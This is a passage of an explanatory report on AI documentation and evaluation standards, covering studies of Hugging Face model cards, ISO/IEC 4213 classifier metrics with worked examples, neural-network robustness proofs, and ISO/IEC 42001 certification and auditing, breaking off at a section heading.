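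They found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models, or about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the undocumented models had few users. They then searched each card's headings and text for keywords to determine which sections it contained. The table shows the results for all cards and for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
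|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained their models, but few described the models' limits or how well they worked. The share of model cards with a limitations section fell between 2020 and 2022. Only 2% of cards had an environmental section, and software had generated about 85% of those sections automatically, so even fewer developers had considered the subject.

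Evaluation sections that gave results tended to give totals for a whole test set. They mostly lacked the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had made central to the card. Liang and colleagues found sentences reporting results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, but that figure is probably too low because they removed tables from the cards before analysing the text.

The journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, adds that only 20% of the top 100 cards had all the recommended sections. Organisations followed the template more closely than individuals did. Keyword counts show only whether a section exists, not whether its contents are accurate or useful.

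*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a later check of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. The higher figure for evaluation is weak evidence of improvement because the sample was small and the scoring method was different.

### Did adding a card change downloads?

Popular models have longer and fuller cards, but this may be because developers take more care over models that many people use. To test whether cards attract users, Liang and colleagues chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each, which took about 40 minutes on average. For comparison, the team randomly selected 92 similar models and left them unchanged.

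The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They estimated the effect by subtracting the change for the comparison group from the change for models with new cards. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the larger batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the new cards had no visible effect.

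Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. This is a weak explanation because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday effect. The experiment produced one positive and one null result from 42 models, which does not settle the question. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's value, because a good card should sometimes lead a reader to decide against the model.

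### The case for and against free-form cards

Free-form model cards are hard to compare because each developer decides what to measure and on which data. For example, one card in the Hugging Face study reports 91.9% accuracy, and another reports 82% on a fifth of the developer's own dataset.

Checking a card is even harder. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards are not peer reviewed as scientific papers are. A reader without the test data cannot repeat the test, and a missing limitations section could mean that the developer found no problems, did not look for any, or chose not to disclose them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended combining them with other methods such as third-party audits.

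Critics also questioned whether cards reached the right readers. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2023) observed that analysts without formal training were increasingly using language models whose documentation was written mainly for experts. They explored interactive cards that let readers try the model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

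The argument for free-form documents is that people would not have written stricter ones. Gebru and colleagues found that no single format suited every organisation, and expected creators to write datasheets only if the work fitted their existing routines. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, partly because compulsory outside checks on immature requirements could hold back a young industry. The 32,111 cards on Hugging Face partly support this argument, but nobody tested a stricter form alongside the flexible one, and more than half of the models had no card.

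The argument for flexibility is also stronger for the choice of topics than for the measurements. A translation model and a face classifier need different cards, but two face classifiers can report the same types of error rate, calculated in the same way for the same groups. Standardising those calculations would leave developers free to write the rest as they liked.

Other projects soon built on the cards, before ISO, NIST and lawmakers produced their own documentation templates. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapts model and data cards to the requirements of EU regulation. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) includes both kinds of card among the components of an open model release. It requires an open licence for the cards but only recommends what they should cover. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends datasheets, advising organisations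 not to register any training dataset without one.

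## An agreed vocabulary and the first performance measures (2020 to 2026)

Two developers can fill in the same model card and mean different things by the same word. In machine learning, developers use "validation data" to tune a model before the final test, whereas in medicine "validation" often means the final test. SC 42 published two documents in 2022 to settle such terms. ISO/IEC 22989 is a general vocabulary of AI, and ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine-learning system. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in October 2022, builds on both and covers how to measure the performance of classifiers.

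### What the vocabulary covers

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts or decisions, for objectives that humans have set. CEN adopted the text without changes in June 2023. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), groups the terms under seven headings, including data, neural networks, trustworthiness and computer vision. The rest of the document explains concepts such as supervised learning, retraining and automation.

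ISO/IEC 23053 describes the components of a generic machine-learning system and what each one does. Both this standard and the vocabulary have readers outside the AI committees. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which deals with measurements that the law regulates, puts the vocabulary first in its overview, *International Standards on AI*. However, the vocabulary does not bind lawmakers, and the AI Act has its own definition of risk.

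### The missing terms for generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the vocabulary came out. A chatbot fits the definition of an AI system, but the 2022 edition has no entries for "prompt", "foundation model" or "large language model".

ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) would add generative AI terms. It defines a generative AI system as one based on techniques and models that "aim to generate new content". A foundation model is one that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks". A token is a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful". The draft also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

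The draft describes a large language model as having "a large number of parameters" but gives no figure, so it is unclear whether a small model qualifies. The definition of a token also fits current practice poorly, because language models commonly split rare words into fragments that mean nothing on their own.

A matching amendment to the machine-learning framework has moved just as slowly. ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) dates the start of that work to October 2023. National bodies voted on both amendments between August and November 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed both as drafts on which voting had closed. The European editions of both amendments are planned for publication on 17 March 2027, more than four and a half years after the original vocabulary. ISO registered a second amendment to the framework three weeks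 before voting on the first ended.

Until the amendments come out, the 2022 vocabulary that other standards cite has no definition of a prompt or a foundation model. SC 42 is already drafting guidance on the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output, so each drafting group has to define these terms itself or rely on an unfinished text. The delay has little effect on standards for classifiers, because the terms they use were already well established.

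### Counting right and wrong answers

The details of TS 4213 below come from India's identical edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). A classifier sorts items into classes, such as "ill" and "healthy". Most of the measures in TS 4213 start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's answers with the "ground truth", the correct label for each item.

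Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It finds 80 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms.

| | Actually ill | Actually healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags as ill | 80 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| Program clears as healthy | 20 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The next table compares the program with a rule that declares everyone healthy.

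| Measure | Formula | Program | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 94.9% | 99% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.14 | Undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.24 | 0 |

The rule has the higher accuracy, although it finds none of the ill people. Recall is the share of ill people the program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which here is only about one in seven. TS 4213 therefore recommends against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are known to be reasonably balanced. It also suggests calculating the score of a trivial rule like this one as a baseline for judging a figure such as 94.9%.

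F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. It gives them equal weight, but a missed illness may cost far more than a false alarm. TS 4213 provides a general version for such cases:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Fβ gives more weight to recall when β is above 1 and more weight to precision when β is below 1. The screening program scores 0.41 with β = 2 and 0.17 with β = 0.5, so an Fβ score means little to a buyer unless the supplier also reports the value of β.

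Precision also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If the supplier tests the same program on 5,000 ill and 5,000 healthy people, and it still finds 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, even though the program is no better than before. A hospital that bought it because of those figures would find that six out of seven alarms in the general population were false.

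### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers produce a probability, and the user chooses the threshold above which that probability counts as a positive answer. TS 4213 illustrates this with an example classifier at five thresholds. The last three columns of the table below apply the classifier's rates to the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

| Threshold | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate | Ill people found | False alarms | Precision |
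|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 68 | 198 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 75 | 297 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 96 | 1,386 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 100 | 5,841 | 0.02 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve measures how well the classifier ranks ill people above healthy ones. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

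Joining the five points in the table gives an area under the curve of about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but at a threshold of 0.3 more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The curve cannot show this because neither of its rates depends on how many people are ill. For unbalanced data, TS 4213 recommends plotting precision against recall instead.

One sentence in TS 4213 misleadingly links higher precision with detecting more true positives, but in the table precision is highest at the threshold that finds the fewest ill people.

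### Averaging over several classes

With three or more classes, the tester also has to choose which type of average to use. TS 4213 has an example with 4,964 items in classes A, B and C, with 87% of them in B. The classifier finds 92% of the items in A, 88% of those in B and only 29% of those in C.

- **Micro-average F1** pools all the items before calculating the score, and gives 85.9%. Here it equals overall accuracy.
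- **Macro-average F1** calculates a score for each class and counts the classes equally, which gives 63.9%.
- **Weighted-average F1** counts each class according to its size, which gives 87.6%.

All three figures describe the same predictions, but only the macro-average shows the problem with class C. It suits uses in which every class is equally important. A supplier could choose the most flattering average, so TS 4213 requires the report to state the reason for the choice.

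Even "accuracy" has more than one meaning in this example. If the tester treats class C as a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 89.4%, because the classifier correctly rejects most items from other classes. TS 4213 also uses "accuracy" for a single class to mean the share of that class's items that the classifier recognises, which is 29% for C.

Some programs can attach several labels to one item. Suppose the correct labels for a text are "hostile", "opinion" and "disinformation", and a program with six possible labels assigns only the first two. The exact match ratio counts the whole answer as wrong. Hamming loss, the share of label decisions that are wrong, is one sixth. The Jaccard index, the number of labels in both the prediction and the correct answer divided by the number in either, is two thirds.

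### Rules for a fair comparison

TS 4213 also covers test conditions. ISO and IEC documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a company only has to meet the requirements to claim conformity.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The same for all models compared, with no overlap with the training data | Representative of the intended use |
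| Tuning | No use of information from the test set | Report the settings chosen for each model |
| Equipment | No changes during the assessment; report any hardware or software acceleration | The same environment for all models |
| Scores | Give the basis for choosing an average over several classes | Do not compare models by accuracy if the classes are unbalanced |
| Chance | Account for the number and distribution of test samples | Report significance tests, or state that there were none |

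Keeping the test items out of the training data is sometimes not enough. TS 4213 gives the example of a program that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers, using several recordings of each person. If one person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data, the program can recognise the voice and use the label it learned for that person. It will then do worse on new speakers. The solution is to put all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data.

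The way data is collected can also reveal the correct answers. If every cat photograph is sharp and every dog photograph is blurred, a program can score well by detecting sharpness. TS 4213 recommends balancing such differences between the classes and reporting those that remain.

A gap between two scores may also be due to chance. In one of the examples in TS 4213, a new model has 97.8% accuracy and the previous best has 96.2%. On a test of 500 items, the new model would make 11 errors and the old one 19. The McNemar test, one of several that the specification describes, uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the new model corrects eight of the old model's errors and makes no new ones, there are eight such items and the new model is right on all of them. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the models were equally good. If the two models never fail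 on the same item, there are 30 such items, and the new model is right on 19 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

Testing many models increases the risk of a false finding. If each of 20 independent comparisons carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. TS 4213 describes corrections for this but gives no procedure for a confidence interval around a single model's score.

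Figures from different tests are easy to mix up, and the specification's list of published results seems to do so. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the list gives an accuracy of 63.3% and an error rate of 37.5% for the model's first choice. The two figures would add up to 100% if they came from the same test, but they add up to 100.8%.

The final clause recommends that a report cover the source, size and composition of the data, how the tester established the ground truth, the numbers of correct and false positives, the hardware and software, and the time per answer. Model cards that followed it would be much easier to compare than the free-form cards on Hugging Face. But the list does not include separate results for groups such as darker-skinned women.

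### The revision

SC 42 had decided by May 2024 to revise TS 4213, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). Its successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), entered the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026. The German edition of the draft is dated July, and DIN still listed it as a draft in November.

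The added tasks need their own measures. Regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, so it has no true or false positives, and testers usually measure how far the predictions are from the actual values. Clustering groups items without labels, so testers often have no correct grouping to compare the results with. A recommendation system has to put the most relevant items near the top, so a test has to account for their order.

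The scope excludes text generation. Two good summaries of an article may share few words, and there is no single correct label to compare them with, so tests of language models need separate documents.

### A checklist of qualities

A program can classify well and still be slow, insecure or impossible to override. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, lists the qualities an evaluation might cover. It adapts a general model of software quality from the SQuaRE series of standards.

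The model has two parts. Product quality covers what the system can do and how it is built: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. Quality in use covers what happens when people use the system: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and how well the system works in different contexts. For AI, SC 42 added qualities such as robustness, transparency, the ability to adapt to new data and a person's ability to take control.

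ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), goes through these qualities in turn. It is aimed at developers and leaves out "exact measurements and thresholds" because they vary from system to system. For many of the older qualities, it refers the reader to the measures in a general software standard, ISO/IEC 25023.

The guide suggests several kinds of test for correctness. An expert panel can review the results of a system that replaces expert judgement, and a simulator can test a system that acts on the physical world. Metamorphic testing checks relationships between inputs and outputs, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. For example, entering a patient's symptoms in a different order should not change the urgency a triage tool assigns to the case.

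The guide explains how to measure some properties in more detail than others. For human control, testers can time a transfer of control, count the operations it needs and check whether it still works when they introduce faults. For transparency, the guide recommends information that is "open, comprehensive and understandable", but gives no way to measure whether it is. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a notice was clear, though they would probably agree on how long a handover took.

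Both documents are under revision. By June 2026, voting had closed on a draft of the new ISO/IEC 25059. The new 25058 was at an early stage, but its working title adds the word "measurement", which suggests that SC 42 intends to fill some of these gaps.

### Proving that a network is robust

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys existing methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing them. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026.

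A typical formal claim is that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. If f is the network, x is an image and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, the claim is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

A toy program shows how a proof works. It reads the brightness of two pixels, a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a stop sign if the score 3a − 2b is greater than 1. An image with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 scores 1.4, so the program reports a stop sign. Suppose dirt on the lens can change each pixel by up to ε. In the worst case, a falls by ε and b rises by ε, which reduces the score to 1.4 − 5ε. If ε is below 0.08, the score stays above 1, so this one calculation proves that the answer is the same for all of the infinitely many images the dirt could produce. A real network has far more inputs and many layers, so finding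 its worst case is much harder.

If ε is 0.1, the claim is false, because a = 0.7 and b = 0.6 give a score of 0.9. Random testing could miss this, because only about 2% of the possible changes within that range lead to a wrong answer. If all changes are equally likely, 20 random tests would find no failure about two times in three. A statistical method estimates how often failures occur, while a proof rules them out within the stated range.

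The proof does not show whether the original answer was right. The rule that declares everyone healthy is perfectly robust, because no change to the input alters its answer. A proof about brightness does not cover a rotated sign, a sign half hidden by a branch, or a camera fault. The proof applies only to the network analysed, so the developer has to repeat the work after retraining.

The user also has to decide where the system needs to be robust. TS 25058 refers to part 2 for the concept of a bounded domain, a clearly defined set of conditions in which the system should work. For a car, this might mean dry roads in daylight. The guide recommends testing throughout that domain, then using rare events and attacks to find where the system fails. When the system's confidence is too low, a backup such as a queue for human review can take over. The organisation then decides whether the system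 is robust enough.

### Why there are no pass marks

None of these documents specifies how good a system must be. TS 4213 sets no minimum recall, ISO/IEC 25059 does not rank the qualities it lists, and TS 25058 leaves the thresholds to the evaluator. Users of the documents also choose the test data, the measure, the β in an F score and the ε in a robustness claim.

One reason is that the same score can be good or bad depending on the use. The screening program's 575 alarms may be acceptable if a cheap and harmless blood test can then pick out the 80 people who are ill. The same precision would be unacceptable in a program that freezes bank accounts without review. The harm from a missed case varies just as much, and a general committee on AI is badly placed to judge how much harm either false alarms or missed cases would do in a particular use.

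A fixed pass mark would also go out of date quickly. TS 4213 lists results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that rise from 63.3% for AlexNet in 2012 to 84.4% for a model from 2019. A pass mark based on the 2012 result would have been too low to be useful seven years later, and revising a standard takes years. A single pass mark would also give developers a reason to tune their models to the test.

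This choice puts buyers at a disadvantage. Developers benefit from a low threshold, and a small hospital or local authority may lack the expertise to set its own. A supplier's statement that it "tested in accordance with TS 4213" can reassure such a buyer without showing whether the program is fit for the people the buyer serves.

It is reasonable to leave pass marks to regulators, industry standards and contracts, provided that at least one of these does set them. A hospital could require a recall of at least 0.95 and a precision of at least 0.10 on its own patients, and use the formulas in TS 4213 to check both. Making so much of the reporting optional is harder to justify. SC 42 could have required every supplier to publish the full confusion matrix and a description of the test data without setting pass marks, and buyers could then have applied their own.

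## Certifying how an organisation manages AI (2023 to 2026)

The measurement standards do not set pass marks. The management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation that develops, sells or uses AI decides what is good enough, who decides and who checks the decision afterwards. CEN has adopted the text as a European standard, and the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) published its edition in May 2026, but the European Commission has found that the standard does not fit the AI Act.

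### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these can extend its procedures to AI. The table applies the clauses to a firm that sells hospitals a tool for sorting emergency patients by urgency.

| Clause | Subject | What the firm does |
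|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Decides which products and offices the management system covers, and identifies the people they affect |
| 5 | Leadership | Top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses controls |
| 7 | Support | Provides staff, training and documents |
| 8 | Operation | Applies the controls, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes |
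| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top managers |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

Clause 6 requires two assessments. The risk assessment covers what could keep the firm from meeting its objectives for AI, and the impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. If the tool underrates the urgency of elderly patients' cases, the firm could lose contracts or face a lawsuit, and a patient could die in the waiting room. A firm that considered only its own losses might buy insurance and leave the tool unchanged.

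An annex to Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) helps companies think of possible risks. According to the table of contents, the annex lists seven sources, including a complex environment, the level of automation and technology that is not yet ready for use.

### Choosing controls and leaving some out

A control is a measure for dealing with a risk, such as a rule that someone must test every new release. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives.

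| Objective | Controls | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Adopting an AI policy and reviewing it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and skills that a system needs |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Design records, testing, release, monitoring and event logs |
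| Data | 5 | Where data come from, their quality and their preparation |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation and notices about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

Companies do not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. They choose controls, from Annex A or elsewhere, to treat the risks they have found, then check Annex A for controls they have overlooked. They then produce a Statement of Applicability, which must justify both the controls they include and those they exclude, as Mohandas explains in a guide for the association Women in CyberSecurity.

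The triage firm might include the controls on data quality and event logs because of the risk to elderly patients. A law firm that only uses a purchased chatbot could exclude the control on acquiring training data because it trains no models. A lack of complaints would be a poor reason to exclude the control on monitoring, because a company that does not monitor its system may never learn of the problems.

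Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls. A buyer who wants to know which controls a supplier left out has to ask for the Statement of Applicability. Companies also have little official help in choosing controls. In June 2026, ISO listed ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing the standard, as an early-stage project.

### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds on impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but gives little detail on how to do one. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, provides that guidance. It contains no requirements, so a company cannot get a certificate for following it.

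The part on process advises a company to decide when in a system's life to carry out an assessment, who should take part, who approves the result and what changes should trigger a review. The company also sets thresholds for sensitive uses that need closer examination and for restricted uses.

The other part covers what to document: the system's purpose, its data and models, where people will use it, whom it affects, and its likely benefits and harms. The assessment also covers failures and foreseeable misuse. For the triage tool, misuse could include a hospital cutting the number of nurses who check its ratings. The firm may not intend this, but it can expect some hospitals to try it.

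The guidance overlaps with a model card, which also describes intended uses and limits. The main difference is that an impact assessment starts with the people affected and can lead the company to change the system or drop it.

### The audit, step by step

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including a two-stage initial audit. Certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to an AI CERTs article on the demand for AI certification.

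The firm first applies to a certification body and proposes a scope, such as the development and support of its triage tool at one office. The certification body checks that it has suitable auditors, calculates how many days they need and plans the audits for the whole three years. A narrow scope makes the audit cheaper, but the certificate covers less.

In stage 1, the auditors review the documents, including the AI policy, the two assessments and the Statement of Applicability. They also check whether the firm has audited itself and whether its top managers have reviewed the results. If the firm is not ready, the auditors point out the gaps before stage 2 begins.

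Stage 2 tests whether people do what the documents describe. The auditors visit the firm to interview staff and examine records, although they can do some of this work remotely. They cannot look at everything. Suppose the firm's procedure requires a separate test on elderly patients before each release, but the firm skipped it for one of the past year's 12 releases. An auditor who picks three releases at random has a one in four chance of finding the gap.

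If the auditor finds that the test is missing, this is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. A single lapse like this would normally be minor. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, as it would if the firm had never carried out an impact assessment. The firm must find the cause of each nonconformity and correct it. The certification body can accept a plan for correcting minor ones, but it must verify that major ones have been corrected before it grants a certificate. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

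People who did not take part in the audit then make the decision, which can be quick. According to the certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, the auditors' last day on site was 2 April 2026, and the certification body decided a week later. The certificate requires the first surveillance audit by 9 April 2027.

Surveillance audits are shorter than the initial audit. The auditors follow up earlier findings, look at complaints and changes, and sample other parts of the system. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certification body must audit the whole system again before the three years are over to renew the certificate. It can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope, at any time.

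### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

The general rules apply to auditors of steelworks and software companies alike, so they do not deal with machine learning. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1.

The first addition concerns competence. An auditor who does not know the difference between training data and test data could easily accept a worthless test report. Under the general rules, each certification body decides what its auditors need to know about a technical field. The new standard sets generic and specific technical requirements for AI, and covers how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links these criteria to the newness of the market.

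The second is audit time. Certification bodies compete for clients, and the easiest way to offer a lower price is to spend fewer days on the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to have a documented procedure for calculating audit time but leaves the method to them. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a compulsory annex on audit time and worked examples, which together take up 14 of its 31 pages, according to the contents list (ISO, 2025).

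The third concerns impartiality. The general rules forbid a certification body from consulting on management systems. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it must normally wait two years before certifying that company. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a clause on conflicts of interest. But the company still chooses and pays the certification body, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of choosing, paying and checking auditors, using pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants, chosen at random, received an auditor by lot. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution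 by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which of them mattered most. The audits also relied on measurements of smoke and waste water, which inspectors can repeat more easily than a judgement about an AI policy.

Several well-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, Anthropic (2025) in January 2025 and Microsoft by March 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) describes independent certification as credible only from the second half of 2025. That is a little harsh, because the early certification bodies could already be accredited under general rules. But auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits depended more on the certification body than they do now.

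### What Microsoft's certificate covers

Microsoft's certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, and the related chat service. According to Microsoft (2025), the certification body was Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Microsoft gives customers access to the certificate and audit report.

Microsoft says an independent party has validated how it manages "risks and opportunities" in developing, deploying and operating the two products. This is useful to a company about to let Copilot read its email, because it indicates that Microsoft has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records, and that an auditor has checked a sample of this work.

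None of this shows how often Copilot gets a summary wrong, whether a malicious email can trick it into revealing a confidential file, or whether it works as well in Polish as in English. Microsoft may have tested all of this, and the auditor may have seen the reports, but the certificate would not mean that the results were good, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for products. The certificate also would not show whether a new version of the underlying language model behaves like the old one.

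Other certificates have similar limits. AWS's certificate covers four services. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers, and an audit of AWS does not show how those developers trained their models. Anthropic describes its certificate as validation of a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Auditdata's certificate covers the company's use of AI in areas such as software development and consulting, and states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

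A product certificate would need a different scheme, with requirements for the product itself. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment have drafted ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems. According to OIML, the draft was open for comments until 3 November 2026.

### How many organisations have a certificate

The ISO Survey, an annual count of management system certificates, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. Global ACI, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, summarises the results in *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey counts only certificates from accredited certification bodies.

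| Standard | Valid certificates on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,611,729 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 739,390 |
| ISO 45001 (health and safety at work) | 599,532 |
| All standards in the survey | More than 3.28 million |

The three largest standards account for about 90% of the certificates, which leaves roughly 330,000 for all the others, including the AI standard (ISO/IEC 42001) and the much older one on information security. In April 2026, BSI (2026), which publishes British standards and also sells certification, reported that only "a small number of organizations" had a certificate for the AI standard.

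Not every leading developer advertises certification to ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, does not include the standard among the three audit programmes it lists for the company's enterprise products, all of which deal with security or privacy.

Demand seems to come largely from customers. AI CERTs reports that buyers of cloud services now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance, and that companies mainly want a certificate to stand out from competitors. AI CERTs has a commercial interest in certification, but the motive is plausible. It affects how much a certificate is worth, because a company that wants one mainly for sales has little reason to do more than the auditor requires.

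### Do good procedures lead to good results?

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can follow its procedures and still sell a bad product. The triage firm could test its tool on elderly patients, find that it misses one urgent case in five, record that managers accept the risk, and pass the audit. An auditor could question the decision, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to cite.

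The reply is that a good test result is of little use without stable procedures. A score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the firm retrains the tool every month and nobody has to repeat the test, last year's score is weak evidence about the tool in use today. Procedures also determine whether anyone looks for problems and whether complaints from hospitals reach the people who can fix them.

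Both arguments are reasonable, but they can be checked against what happened after companies were certified to older standards. The best evidence for the reply comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that sets no emission limits, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rates. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared about 3,700 industrial facilities in the United States, some of which had joined ISO 14001. They used a statistical model to account for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. They estimated that certified facilities spent about 25 fewer days a year in breach of air pollution rules than they would have without certification. Because facilities chose whether to join, the estimate depends on how well the model corrected for that difference.

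The evidence on ISO 9001 is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Safety is not the purpose of ISO 9001, and although injury rates fell slightly, the total cost of injuries did not.

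Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after certification, but improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate worked mainly as a signal to customers, which is close to what critics of ISO/IEC 42001 fear.

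The older studies give some evidence that procedures can improve results, but no reason for a buyer to accept a certificate in place of test results. Conditions were also more favourable for environmental certification than they are for AI, because air pollution rules set limits and regulators recorded which facilities broke them. A facility with good procedures therefore had a clear target and a reason to meet it. The triage firm sets its own target unless a regulator or a customer sets one.

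Researchers will need similar records of harm to find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 works. SC 42 has started a project, ISO/IEC 25870, on what data to include in reports of AI incidents, but it was still at an early stage in June 2026.

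## Auditing the AI system itself (2023 to 2026)

A hospital that wants to know how a triage tool treats elderly patients needs an audit of the tool itself, in addition to any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate its maker holds. The audit draws on test results, the developer's records and information about how customers use the tool. Someone has to choose the criteria, and the auditor needs enough access to apply them.

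### An audit by the company's own staff

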